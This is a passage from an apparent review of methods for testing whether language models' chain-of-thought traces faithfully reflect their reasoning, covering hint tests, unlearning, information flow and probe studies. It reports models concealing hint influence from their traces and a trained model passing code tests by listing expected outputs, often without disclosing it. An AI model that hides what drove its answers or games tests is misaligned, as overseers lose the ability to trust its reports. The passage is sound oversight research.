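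The researchers then told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. They measured the share of all cued responses that followed the preference without recording the decision. The gap in this share between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models, but in all three Qwen 3.5 models this was mostly because such responses became more common for user messages. Evidently, asking for better disclosure does not reliably improve it.

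A cue delivered through a tool may also have had less effect on the answers. Each question had two sides, so an answer that ignored the cue could still match it by chance, and only 43 to 58 percent of answers matched. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If more of the matches happened by chance when the cue came through a tool, the traces would mention the cue less often even if they were equally faithful.

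### When a trace leaves out the hint

A trace can omit a hint and still be accurate in everything it includes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation involves so many influences that any readable account has to leave most of them out.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama-3-8B, on school science and yes-or-no questions. The results were poor by the usual standard. In every combination of model, test and hint, at least 80 percent of the switched answers had a trace that didn't mention the hint. They then looked for signs that these traces still affected the answers.

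Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which Paul and colleagues had used to separate the effects of the question and the trace. Here it splits the effect of the hint. Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the hint, let c and c_h be the traces the model writes for each, and let p be the probability of the hinted option:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

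$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted option's probability when the hint is added to the question but the model is still given the trace it wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the question has no hint but the model is given the trace it wrote with one. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 10 percent with the plain question and its own trace, 40 percent when only the hint is added, and 35 percent when only the trace is swapped. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25.

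With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three tests, and often about as large as the direct effect. So the hint led the model to write a silent trace arguing for the hinted option, and that trace then made the option more probable. Some of the indirect effect could be copying, though, because a trace written under the hint may state the hinted answer, and Garcia found that small models readily copy a stated answer.

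Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentioned the hint. If c of n switched responses mention it, this is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this figure reached almost 90 percent at k = 16. The figure has to rise with k if any traces mention the hint, so the rise is not good evidence for the researchers' view that the models left the hint out of many traces for lack of space. A model that mentions the hint in one trace out of ten will do so at least once in 16 tries about 81 percent of the time, whatever the reason it omits the hint from the others. For the hints that used black squares or hidden metadata, the figure barely rose, so the small models almost never mentioned them.

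Their own judge was also weak. Only 36 percent of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real mentions. They repeated two of their other checks on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

The objection is correct that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a trace false. But this hint stands out from the thousands of other influences because the model would have answered b without the professor. A reader who sees only an argument about rashes will wrongly think that the medical facts decided the answer, and will misjudge what it would take to change it. The omission matters a great deal to someone checking whether the model can be swayed, though it may not matter much to a student who wants to learn about anaphylaxis.

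A trace can also err the other way, by mentioning a hint that made no difference. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes steering models, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, to acknowledge cues more often. Before steering, these models chose the cued option 41 to 71 percent of the time, but the test didn't check whether the cue had changed their answers, so more acknowledgment didn't necessarily mean more faithfulness.

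A system can even get a perfect disclosure rate without its model writing better traces. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves this for a program that removes any hint not cited in the explanation as a reason for the answer, then runs the question again. The answer returns to what it was without the hint, so the only answer changes left to count are those where the explanation discloses the hint. This benefits the user because undisclosed hints no longer affect the answer.

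### Predicting the next answer

A broader test is whether a rationale helps a reader predict the model's answer to a similar question, a property called *simulatability*. If a model writes that it chose "heat" because radiators warm a room, you would expect it to choose "heat" wherever that option appears. Phi-3-mini kept answering A when the researchers moved "heat" to other letters, so a reader relying on that explanation would have predicted wrongly. With this test, researchers don't have to guess in advance which cue to plant, because any hidden influence that changes the answer can cause a wrong prediction.

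Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to 18 models. A model reads a short profile, such as that of a patient with chest pain, and gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the patient has heart disease, with an explanation. The researchers then pick a second real profile from the same data that differs in at most two features, perhaps age and cholesterol. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first profile and answer and guesses how the original model will answer the second. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

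$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

A score of 1 means that the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 means that it doesn't help, and a negative score means that it makes prediction worse. The six small models in the study are Qwen 3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. The table gives their results and those of four larger models, as percentages averaged over five predictors and seven datasets.

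| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2 | 71.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3 | 76.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2 | 80.3 | 29.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
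| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |

Every model's explanations helped on average, and Gemma 3 4B had the highest score of the 18. The smallest models did worst. About 15 percent of Qwen 3 0.6B's explanations and 13 percent of Gemma 3 1B's led all five predictors to the wrong answer, compared with 6 to 9 percent for the larger models that Mayne and colleagues list.

Some cases were worse than the averages suggest. On moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, explanations from the two smallest Qwen models and all the Gemma models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it wouldn't intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

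Part of the gain may have little to do with faithfulness. Without an explanation, predictors too often expected the answer to change when it stayed the same. Explanations roughly halved this error for three of the five predictors, but they might do that just by making the first answer sound settled. Mayne and colleagues also swapped in explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. These worked nearly as well, with a normalised gain of 31.2 percent for the Qwen models, compared with 34.2 percent for their own explanations. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, which suggests some self-knowledge, but about nine-tenths of the benefit came from any competent explanation of the same answer.

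An explanation can also score low because the model answers inconsistently, which makes its answers hard to predict however good the explanation is. Mayne and colleagues estimate from repeated runs that even a perfect predictor would have scored only 78 percent for Qwen 3 32B.

These results are weaker evidence about traces on exam questions. The tasks had two possible answers, and the explanation came before the answer in some cases and after it in others. When the researchers used the Qwen models' traces in place of their explanations, the traces still helped, but less. Exam questions are also harder to vary. Changing a patient's age leaves the same kind of decision to make, but changing "bradycardia" to another symptom tests whether the model knows a different fact, and its first trace can't show whether it does.

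Mayne and colleagues argue that tests like theirs will have to replace planted hints, because newer models increasingly ignore hints, which leaves nothing to measure. That may be true of the leading models, but hints still changed about a quarter of the answers from the two small models in Young's study.

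## Testing a trace from inside the model

Tests that edit a trace or change a question compare a model's outputs before and after the change. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure *self-consistency*, which is whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A model might use one set of parameters to pick bradycardia and another to write about heart rates, and training might have made their outputs agree. The model would then pass the tests even though its explanation described nothing that led to the answer.

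Parcalabescu and Frank compared eight existing tests by running them on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1 to 65 percent, depending on the test. GPT-2, an early and weak model, kept its answer after almost every edit to its traces. It therefore scored about 100 percent on tests that count keeping the answer as faithful and about 0 percent on tests that count changing it as faithful.

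These results show that the tests measure different things, but the broader argument is slightly overstated. When an inserted mistake changes the answer, the text did affect it, though we learn little from this about unedited traces.

### Comparing which words mattered

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each token of the question contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output's probability when the token is added to some selection S of the other tokens:

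$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the number of tokens and v is the output's probability when the model sees only the selected tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens. The output's probability is 20 percent with neither, 40 percent with only the first, 30 percent with only the second and 90 percent with both. Adding the first token raises the probability by 20 points if it is added before the second and by 60 points if it is added after, so its value is the average, 40 points. The second token's value, calculated the same way, is 30 points. The number of possible selections doubles with every extra token, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a random sample of them.

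The method scales the question tokens' contributions so that their absolute values add up to 1, averages them over all the tokens of the explanation, and takes the cosine similarity between the answer's list and the explanation's. If three tokens contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the explanation, the score is about 0.26. A score of 1 would mean the answer and the explanation depended on the question's tokens in the same proportions.

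Most scores were close to zero. On three tasks, scores for traces ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, and the highest came from GPT-2 on a task where it was only guessing. A trace can also score high when its explanation is wrong, because the same word can affect the answer and the trace for different reasons. For example, "bradycardia" might affect the answer because it stands out from the other options, but affect the trace by prompting a paragraph about heart rates. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency, though they think it gets closer to the model's workings.

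### Making a model forget a step

If you delete "seven sevens are 49" from a trace, the model still knows that seven sevens are 49 and can use the fact anyway. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the fact from the model's parameters. Their test has five steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly, then again with a trace. The researchers keep only questions where the two answers agree, because otherwise the model may have reached them by different reasoning.
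2. They split the trace into sentences, usually six to eight.
3. They train the model to make one sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less probable. They change only one set of parameters in each layer, which earlier research had identified as a store of facts. To limit the damage, they also train the model to keep its predictions steady on four sentences from other traces.
4. They check that the model has partly forgotten the sentence and little else.
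5. They ask the original question again, without a trace. If the answer changes, they count the sentence as faithful.

They repeat this for each sentence, starting from the original model. A trace counts as faithful if forgetting any one of its sentences changes the answer.

The check in step 4 has three parts. *Efficacy* is the fall in the sentence's probability as a share of what it was before:

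$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

*Specificity* is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset that the model still answers as before. The researchers also compare accuracy on MMLU before and after, but only for ten sampled traces. Average efficacy was 19 to 72 percent, depending on the model and dataset. Specificity was about 95 to 99 percent, and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points.

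The table shows the percentage of traces counted as faithful. The second figure in each cell comes from a version of Lanham and colleagues' inserted-mistake test.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
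| Llama-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |

In 12 of the 16 comparisons, making the model forget a step changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the text. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests that edit the text may underestimate faithfulness. They regard their own figures as a lower bound, since a model that has forgotten one reason may still have another for the same answer.

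The figures are a lower bound only if the forgetting affected nothing beyond the targeted sentence. General damage to the model can't explain most of the changes, because forgetting a single sentence changed the answer 8 to 32 percent of the time, while answers to the unrelated questions changed at most 5 percent of the time. But unrelated questions can't reveal damage limited to the same topic. Making a model forget that anaphylaxis causes a rash could also disturb other information about anaphylaxis, and so change an answer that never depended on the rash. A stricter control would make the model forget an equally relevant sentence that it hadn't written.

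Sentences that state the answer are another problem for this test. In one example, making the model forget the sentence that stated its conclusion lowered the probability of that answer. But training a model not to write "the answer is bradycardia" may just teach it to avoid bradycardia, regardless of how it originally reached that answer.

The results also depend on how strongly the researchers alter the model. In trial runs with Llama-3.2-3B on 30 ARC-Challenge questions, 30 percent of traces counted as faithful at a weak setting and 77 percent at a stronger one, with specificity between 97 and 98 percent both times. A still stronger setting raised the figure to 97 percent but cut specificity to 81 percent. Tutek and colleagues chose the setting with the highest efficacy that kept specificity at about 95 percent, without considering the faithfulness score. That rule is fair, but a percentage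 from this test means little unless the setting is reported with it. They also found a correlation of more than 0.9 between efficacy and the share of faithful traces, which they take as a sign that the traces are generally faithful, but increasing damage to the model would produce the same correlation.

Fifteen graduate students rated how well each of 100 steps supported the model's answer, to test whether the important steps were also convincing. The correlation between their ratings and the effect of forgetting the step was only 0.15. It rose to 0.27 after excluding the steps whose forgetting had made the answer *more* probable. Each step had only one rater, so noise may explain part of the weak correlation, but the result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that what readers find convincing is a poor guide to the model's reasons.

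The test keeps only questions with matching answers, so it leaves out every case where writing the trace changed the model's answer, which is where the trace is most likely to have mattered. Zaman and Srivastava later reused the test and its checks. They reported how many questions were usable, which shows how much the test leaves out, as well as how many traces passed.

### Following information from the question to the answer

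Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat a faithful trace as a channel. Information that decides the answer should pass from the question into the trace and from there to the answer, without a shortcut from question to answer. They set three requirements, writing P for the question, C for the trace and A for the answer:

- *Sufficiency*: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
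- *Completeness*: once you have the trace, the question tells you almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- *Necessity*: changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can be complete by this definition and still leave out what led the model to its answer. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided case for d that ends with "so the answer is d" and never mentions the professor. The trace is complete because a reader can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. The measure does catch a trace that argues for b when the model then answers d because of the hint.

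The researchers measure completeness and necessity in two ways. One blocks *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. They stop the answer from drawing on the question or on the trace, and measure how far the answer probabilities move. The other uses *gradients*, which show how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token's representation. If g is that sensitivity for token t, then

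$$\text{question share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t} \qquad\qquad \text{trace share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

where the sums underneath run over the question, trace and answer. Sensitivities that add up to 3 for the question, 6 for the trace and 1 for the answer give a question share of 30 percent and a trace share of 60 percent. A faithful trace should have a low question share and a high trace share.

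To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Language models acting as judges found an acknowledgment of the hint in 89 percent of Qwen's traces and 54 percent of the larger model's. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but blocking attention to the trace gave the opposite ranking. The attention measures were also unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer, as small models often are after writing a trace. The comparison is a weak test of the gradient measures too, since a meaningless measure would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. The trace share could also rise just because a longer trace has more tokens to add up.

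The more interesting part of the work is the training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for right answers, however it reaches them. Jia and colleagues left the responses and rewards alone and changed only how the model learns from them, in four alternative ways:

- *Update mask*: the answer can't draw on the question while the program computes the update.
- *Gradient mask*: the answer can draw on the question, but the model doesn't learn through that link.
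- *CoT gradient*: only the trace's tokens contribute directly to changes in the parameters.
- *FACT*: the program disturbs the model's representation of the question, so the model learns to rely on it less.

The researchers first trained Gemma 3 1B on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a number that "a Stanford professor guessed", and a model could score 75 percent by always copying it. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but the number seldom appeared in its traces. All four changes made the number appear much more often. Overall accuracy stayed near 75 percent with most methods, but CoT gradient made the model considerably more accurate on problems where the guess was wrong.

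The appearance of the number is weak evidence by itself. When the guess is right, a trace that honestly works out the answer will contain the same number. The researchers therefore altered the guess in either the question or the trace, and measured how far each change moved the answer probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \frac{K_{\text{trace}} - K_{\text{question}}}{K_{\text{trace}} + K_{\text{question}}}$$

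K is the size of the movement. A score of 1 means only the number in the trace mattered, and −1 means only the number in the question did. The score fell further below zero as ordinary training continued. CoT gradient and the two masks kept it near or above zero, while FACT helped less consistently. This is good evidence that the training changed which text the answer depended on, at least for one very small model and one kind of problem.

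CoT gradient, the update mask and FACT made shortcuts easier to see more reliably than they removed them. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to repair faulty programs, and it learned to pass the visible tests by listing their expected outputs. After ordinary training, it almost never revealed this in its traces. With any of the three methods, it often revealed the cheating but continued to cheat. A 12-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics without hints and later given wrong ones. It followed them about equally often after ordinary training and with CoT gradient. With CoT gradient, about 90 percent of the traces that followed a hint contained its value, while after ordinary training the share fell.

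### Removing the concepts that a trace and a direct answer share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for concepts in a model's activations with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The researchers record which features are active when the model is about to answer directly, and which are active when it is about to answer after a trace. They then remove the features common to both from the direct run and measure how far the answer's probability falls:

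$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer after removal})$$

These "concepts" are internal features, so they may not match any words in the trace. For a question about preserving Chinese folk art, an automatic labelling program described one shared feature as Chinese-to-English translation. Wang and colleagues found that some features with a large effect on the answer had no matching words in the trace.

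The table shows the average fall, in percentage points, across all layers. As in the unlearning test, the researchers used only questions where the direct and reasoned answers agreed.

| Model | LogiQA | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.2 | 58.9 | 79.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.7 | 28.2 | 47.9 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 | 27.5 | 37.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 79.8 | 92.4 | 16.9 |
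| Gemma-2-9B | 35.6 | 59.7 | 81.0 | 12.3 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect, so the shared features matter to the direct answer. The result also varies by layer, with Llama-3.1-8B averaging 14.5 points on LogiQA but reaching 35.0 at its best layer.

A large fall is much less clearly a sign of a faithful trace. If a model ignored its trace and answered from the question both times, its activations would be nearly the same in both runs. The runs would share almost all their features, and removing those features would ruin the answer, so purely post-hoc reasoning could get an excellent score.

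The results give some reason to worry about this. All five models have their largest falls on ARC-Easy, followed by OpenbookQA and then LogiQA. Lanham and colleagues found the reverse order when they cut traces short, with ARC-Easy answers depending least on the trace. Their model was much larger, and confidence may explain part of the pattern, since an answer that starts at 95 percent can fall further than one that starts at 50. But high scores seem to go with questions that a model can answer without reasoning.

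Shared features might also represent the answer letter, which is the same in both runs. Wang and colleagues excluded from the ablation the features that are active when the model reads a letter by itself, and the effect barely changed. But reading "B" and preparing to write "B" may involve different features, so this doesn't fully rule out that explanation. Wang and colleagues say that they measure the reuse of features between the two runs and don't claim to have resolved what faithfulness is.

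### How reliance changes along a trace

All the measures so far give a trace or a step a score without asking how reliance changes from beginning to end. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step, cut off everything after it and measured the model's preference for the right answer. The *margin* is the logit of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one:

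$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{\text{margin}_{\text{clean}} - \text{margin}_{\text{corrupted}}}{|\text{margin}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the error shrinks the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If the margin grows to 6, the score is −50, because the model favoured the right answer more strongly after reading the error. The researchers also divide both margins by a constant for each model to make models comparable, but it cancels out of this formula.

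Ye and colleagues tested three small models on 100 examples of each task. On GSM8K, the average score was 97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles with invented words, such as whether Sam the zumpus is also a wumpus, the scores were 21 for Llama, 84 for DeepSeek and −52 for Gemma. Gemma still got 99 percent of these puzzles right. Ye and colleagues conclude that it had worked out the answer before the trace and that the trace only interfered.

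They call the step with the highest score the *reasoning horizon* and place it 70 to 85 percent of the way through a trace. They suggest that later steps contribute little and could be removed. But the individual results cover a wider range. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in mathematics and at step 9 or 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task. In the logic puzzles, it came at step 11 of 16 for Gemma and at the last step for the other two models, so there were no later steps where the score could decline.

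Cutting the trace also makes the scores hard to interpret. When the test puts an error in step 3 of 8, it also removes steps 4 to 8, so the score mixes the harm from the error with the harm from losing the later steps. A low score near the end may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Cutting the trace at the same place without adding an error would help separate the two effects.

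The same study gives an example of a readable signal that the model seems not to use. In the bracket task, the model reads a string such as "[{" and has to give the next closing bracket, while the trace counts the open brackets. A probe could read this count from Gemma's activations with 82 percent accuracy, yet Gemma got none of the answers right. Ye and colleagues infer that the model had the information but couldn't turn it into an answer. But each step of the trace states the count in words, so the probe may have been picking up a number that Gemma had just read in the text. The count also doesn't determine the answer, because one open bracket could be round, square or curly.

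### What the tests cost

These tests suit small models because many such models have public parameters and fit on one or two graphics processors (GPUs). The table lists what each test needs.

| Test | Sizes tested | Access needed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | GPT-2, and 7B to 40B | Token probabilities over many runs | About 4 minutes per example |
| Unlearning | 3B to 8B | Parameters, with permission to retrain them | 16 to 20 hours for about 230 questions, on one or two GPUs |
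| Information flow | 1B to 14B | Parameters and gradients | Four H200 GPUs for the training experiments |
| Shared concepts | 1.7B to 9B | Activations and a sparse autoencoder for that model | About 15 seconds per measurement on one GPU |
| Reliance along a trace | 6.7B to 9B | Logits, plus activations for the probes | Up to five altered traces per question |

Unlearning takes four to five minutes per question, about the same as CC-SHAP. Measuring shared concepts takes 15 seconds if someone has already trained a sparse autoencoder for the model. The update and gradient masks in the information-flow work need memory that grows with the square of the text's length, so Jia and colleagues couldn't use them for the 7-billion-parameter model's long mathematics traces.

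## Whether smaller models are less faithful

Most tests of models' internals have included few large models, so they can't settle whether small models are less faithful than large ones. Either result is plausible. A small model has less stored knowledge, so it may need to work out its answer in writing, in which case the trace would affect the answer. But it also makes more reasoning mistakes, so writing may not help, and it may choose the option letter it is biased towards regardless of its trace.

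### Counting answers that stay the same

After testing one large model in detail, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure to compare a whole family of models. They checked how often each model's direct answer matched its answer after a trace:

$$\text{same-answer rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered the same way with and without a trace}}{\text{all questions}}$$

If a model gives the same answer with its whole reasoning trace as with none of it on 150 of 200 questions, the match rate is 75 percent. Lanham and colleagues treat a high rate as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. The rate predicted the results of their fuller tests well and needed much less computing.

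The models had 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight multiple-choice tests, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On every test except AQuA and LogiQA, it changed its answer more often than any other model, including the smaller ones. The same-answer rate is roughly V-shaped when plotted against model size, with its lowest point at 13 billion parameters.

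Lanham and colleagues explain the two arms of the V separately. Above 13 billion parameters, models can increasingly reach the answer without a trace, so they depend on it less. Below that size, models gained little or no accuracy from a trace, probably because they couldn't use one yet. Models with up to 10 billion parameters are all on the left arm, where smaller models look less faithful.

Lanham and colleagues then used addition problems to vary the difficulty without changing the subject. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the models wrote out the sum instead of picking an option. The same-answer rate rose with model size at every level of difficulty, and at any given size it was higher for easier sums. The left arm of the curve was missing, possibly because the researchers had to leave out their two smallest models, which didn't reliably produce a number.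 Another possible explanation is that the left arm comes from weak models favouring certain letters on multiple-choice questions, which they can't do when writing out a sum.

### Letter bias in the size curve

A model that always answers A gives the same answer with and without a trace. Its same-answer rate would make its reasoning look entirely post-hoc, even though it never worked out an answer. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested how much of the curve such habits could explain.

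They repeated the experiment with three public families of models: Llama 2 chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion) and FLAN-T5 (77 million to 11 billion). They also tested FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model related to FLAN-T5.

To correct for letter bias, they asked each question again without a trace, with the options shuffled, and counted how often the model kept its *letter*. Then they divided:

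$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{same-answer rate}}{\text{share of letters kept after shuffling}}$$

A model that always picks A keeps the same letter when the options are shuffled, so its score stays at 1. A model that follows the content of the options usually has to change its letter, which lowers the denominator and raises the score.

Before the correction, the Pythia models also showed a V-shaped trend, but with the lowest point at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The correction made this V much shallower, because the weakest models had mostly been repeating the same answer letter. From 7 billion parameters up, larger Llama 2 models looked less faithful both before and after the correction. The FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend by themselves.

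So 13 billion parameters isn't a special size, and much of the left arm of the curve probably reflects letter bias. But only the Llama 2 models and FLAN-UL2 reliably beat guessing on all eight tests, so the Pythia curve is poor evidence about models capable enough to answer without their reasoning traces.

### Why the corrected score follows accuracy

Across all models and tests, accuracy explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in the original same-answer rate, but 74 percent of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues conclude that a measure so closely tied to accuracy is too crude to capture faithfulness.

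The formula itself produces part of this correlation. Suppose every question has four options, and the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. A model that is always correct gives the same answer with and without a trace. When the options are shuffled, the right one keeps its letter a quarter of the time, so the model's corrected score is 1 / 0.25 = 4. A model that always picks A scores 1 / 1 = 1. The table adds two more hypothetical models.

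| Imaginary model | Same-answer rate | Letters kept | Corrected score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 | 25% |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Knows half the answers, guesses the rest | 62.5% | 25% | 2.5 | 62.5% |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 25% | 4 | 100% |

In every row, the corrected score is exactly four times the accuracy. This holds for any model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random:

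$$\frac{k + (1-k)/4}{1/4} = 1 + 3k = 4 \times \text{accuracy}$$

The traces of these imaginary models only give them another chance to guess. The corrected score would correlate perfectly with accuracy across such models, whatever their traces contained.

A useful trace pulls a model below this line. Suppose a model knows 40 percent of the answers directly, can work out another 40 percent only in writing, and guesses the rest. Its accuracy with a trace is 85 percent, which corresponds to a score of 3.4 on the line. But its direct answer matches its answer after the trace on only 55 percent of questions, so its actual score is 2.2. Letter bias can also pull a model below the line. A model that knows half the answers and picks A for the rest scores 1.6 instead of 2.5. So the distance from the line isn't a clean measure of the trace's influence either.

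The correlation is consistent with Lanham and colleagues' explanation for the larger models. If capable models need their traces less because they already know the answers, accuracy and matching answers should rise together. But a trace can be unnecessary without being unfaithful, since a model may still use a calculation it didn't need.

### Following the answer through the trace

The same-answer rate compares a model's answer with no trace and with a whole one, so it shows nothing about what happens in between. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the trace in three ways:

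- A *probe* predicted the model's final answer from its activations so far.
- A *forced answer* showed which option the model would give if it had to stop there.
- A *reader*, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the question and the trace so far. It named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the reader can, the model has information about its answer that the text doesn't reveal. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

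On DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary probe on a single token's activations predicted the answer 32 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. This was hardly better than the 28 percent for a probe trained on random labels. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, reached 88 percent. This suggests that information about the answer appears at particular tokens rather than at every one.

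The main experiments used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90 percent confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

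On another MMLU question, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed around step 38, where the model wrote that Python 3 works differently. Boppana and colleagues consider this genuine reasoning.

For a whole test, the measure is the difference between the slopes of the two methods' accuracy over the trace. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85 to 95 percent over the full trace while the reader's rises from 15 to 95, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.8, and the difference is 0.7. A difference near zero means that accuracy from the text and accuracy from the internal signal rise at about the same rate.

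| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows a very clear contrast between MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions take several steps. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA figures are well above zero. The measure also depends on how cautious the reader is. The reader was told that "N/A" was better than guessing too early, so a bolder reader would probably have reached the model's answer sooner.

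Even on GPQA, much of the trace may be unnecessary. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 80 percent and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97 percent of the model's accuracy with half as many tokens. On MMLU, a 95 percent threshold kept the same share of accuracy with 68 percent fewer tokens.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether phrases like "wait" were performative. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe started at 90 percent confidence or more and never fell below it. DeepSeek-R1 changed course or questioned itself in 2.0 percent of the steps in those traces, compared with 4.5 percent in the others. That difference of about two to one is too small to support the abstract's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. Reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction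 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, but not on GPQA.

### What changes from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment with four smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for each model, averaged over the whole trace.

| Model | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.5% |
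| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.8% |
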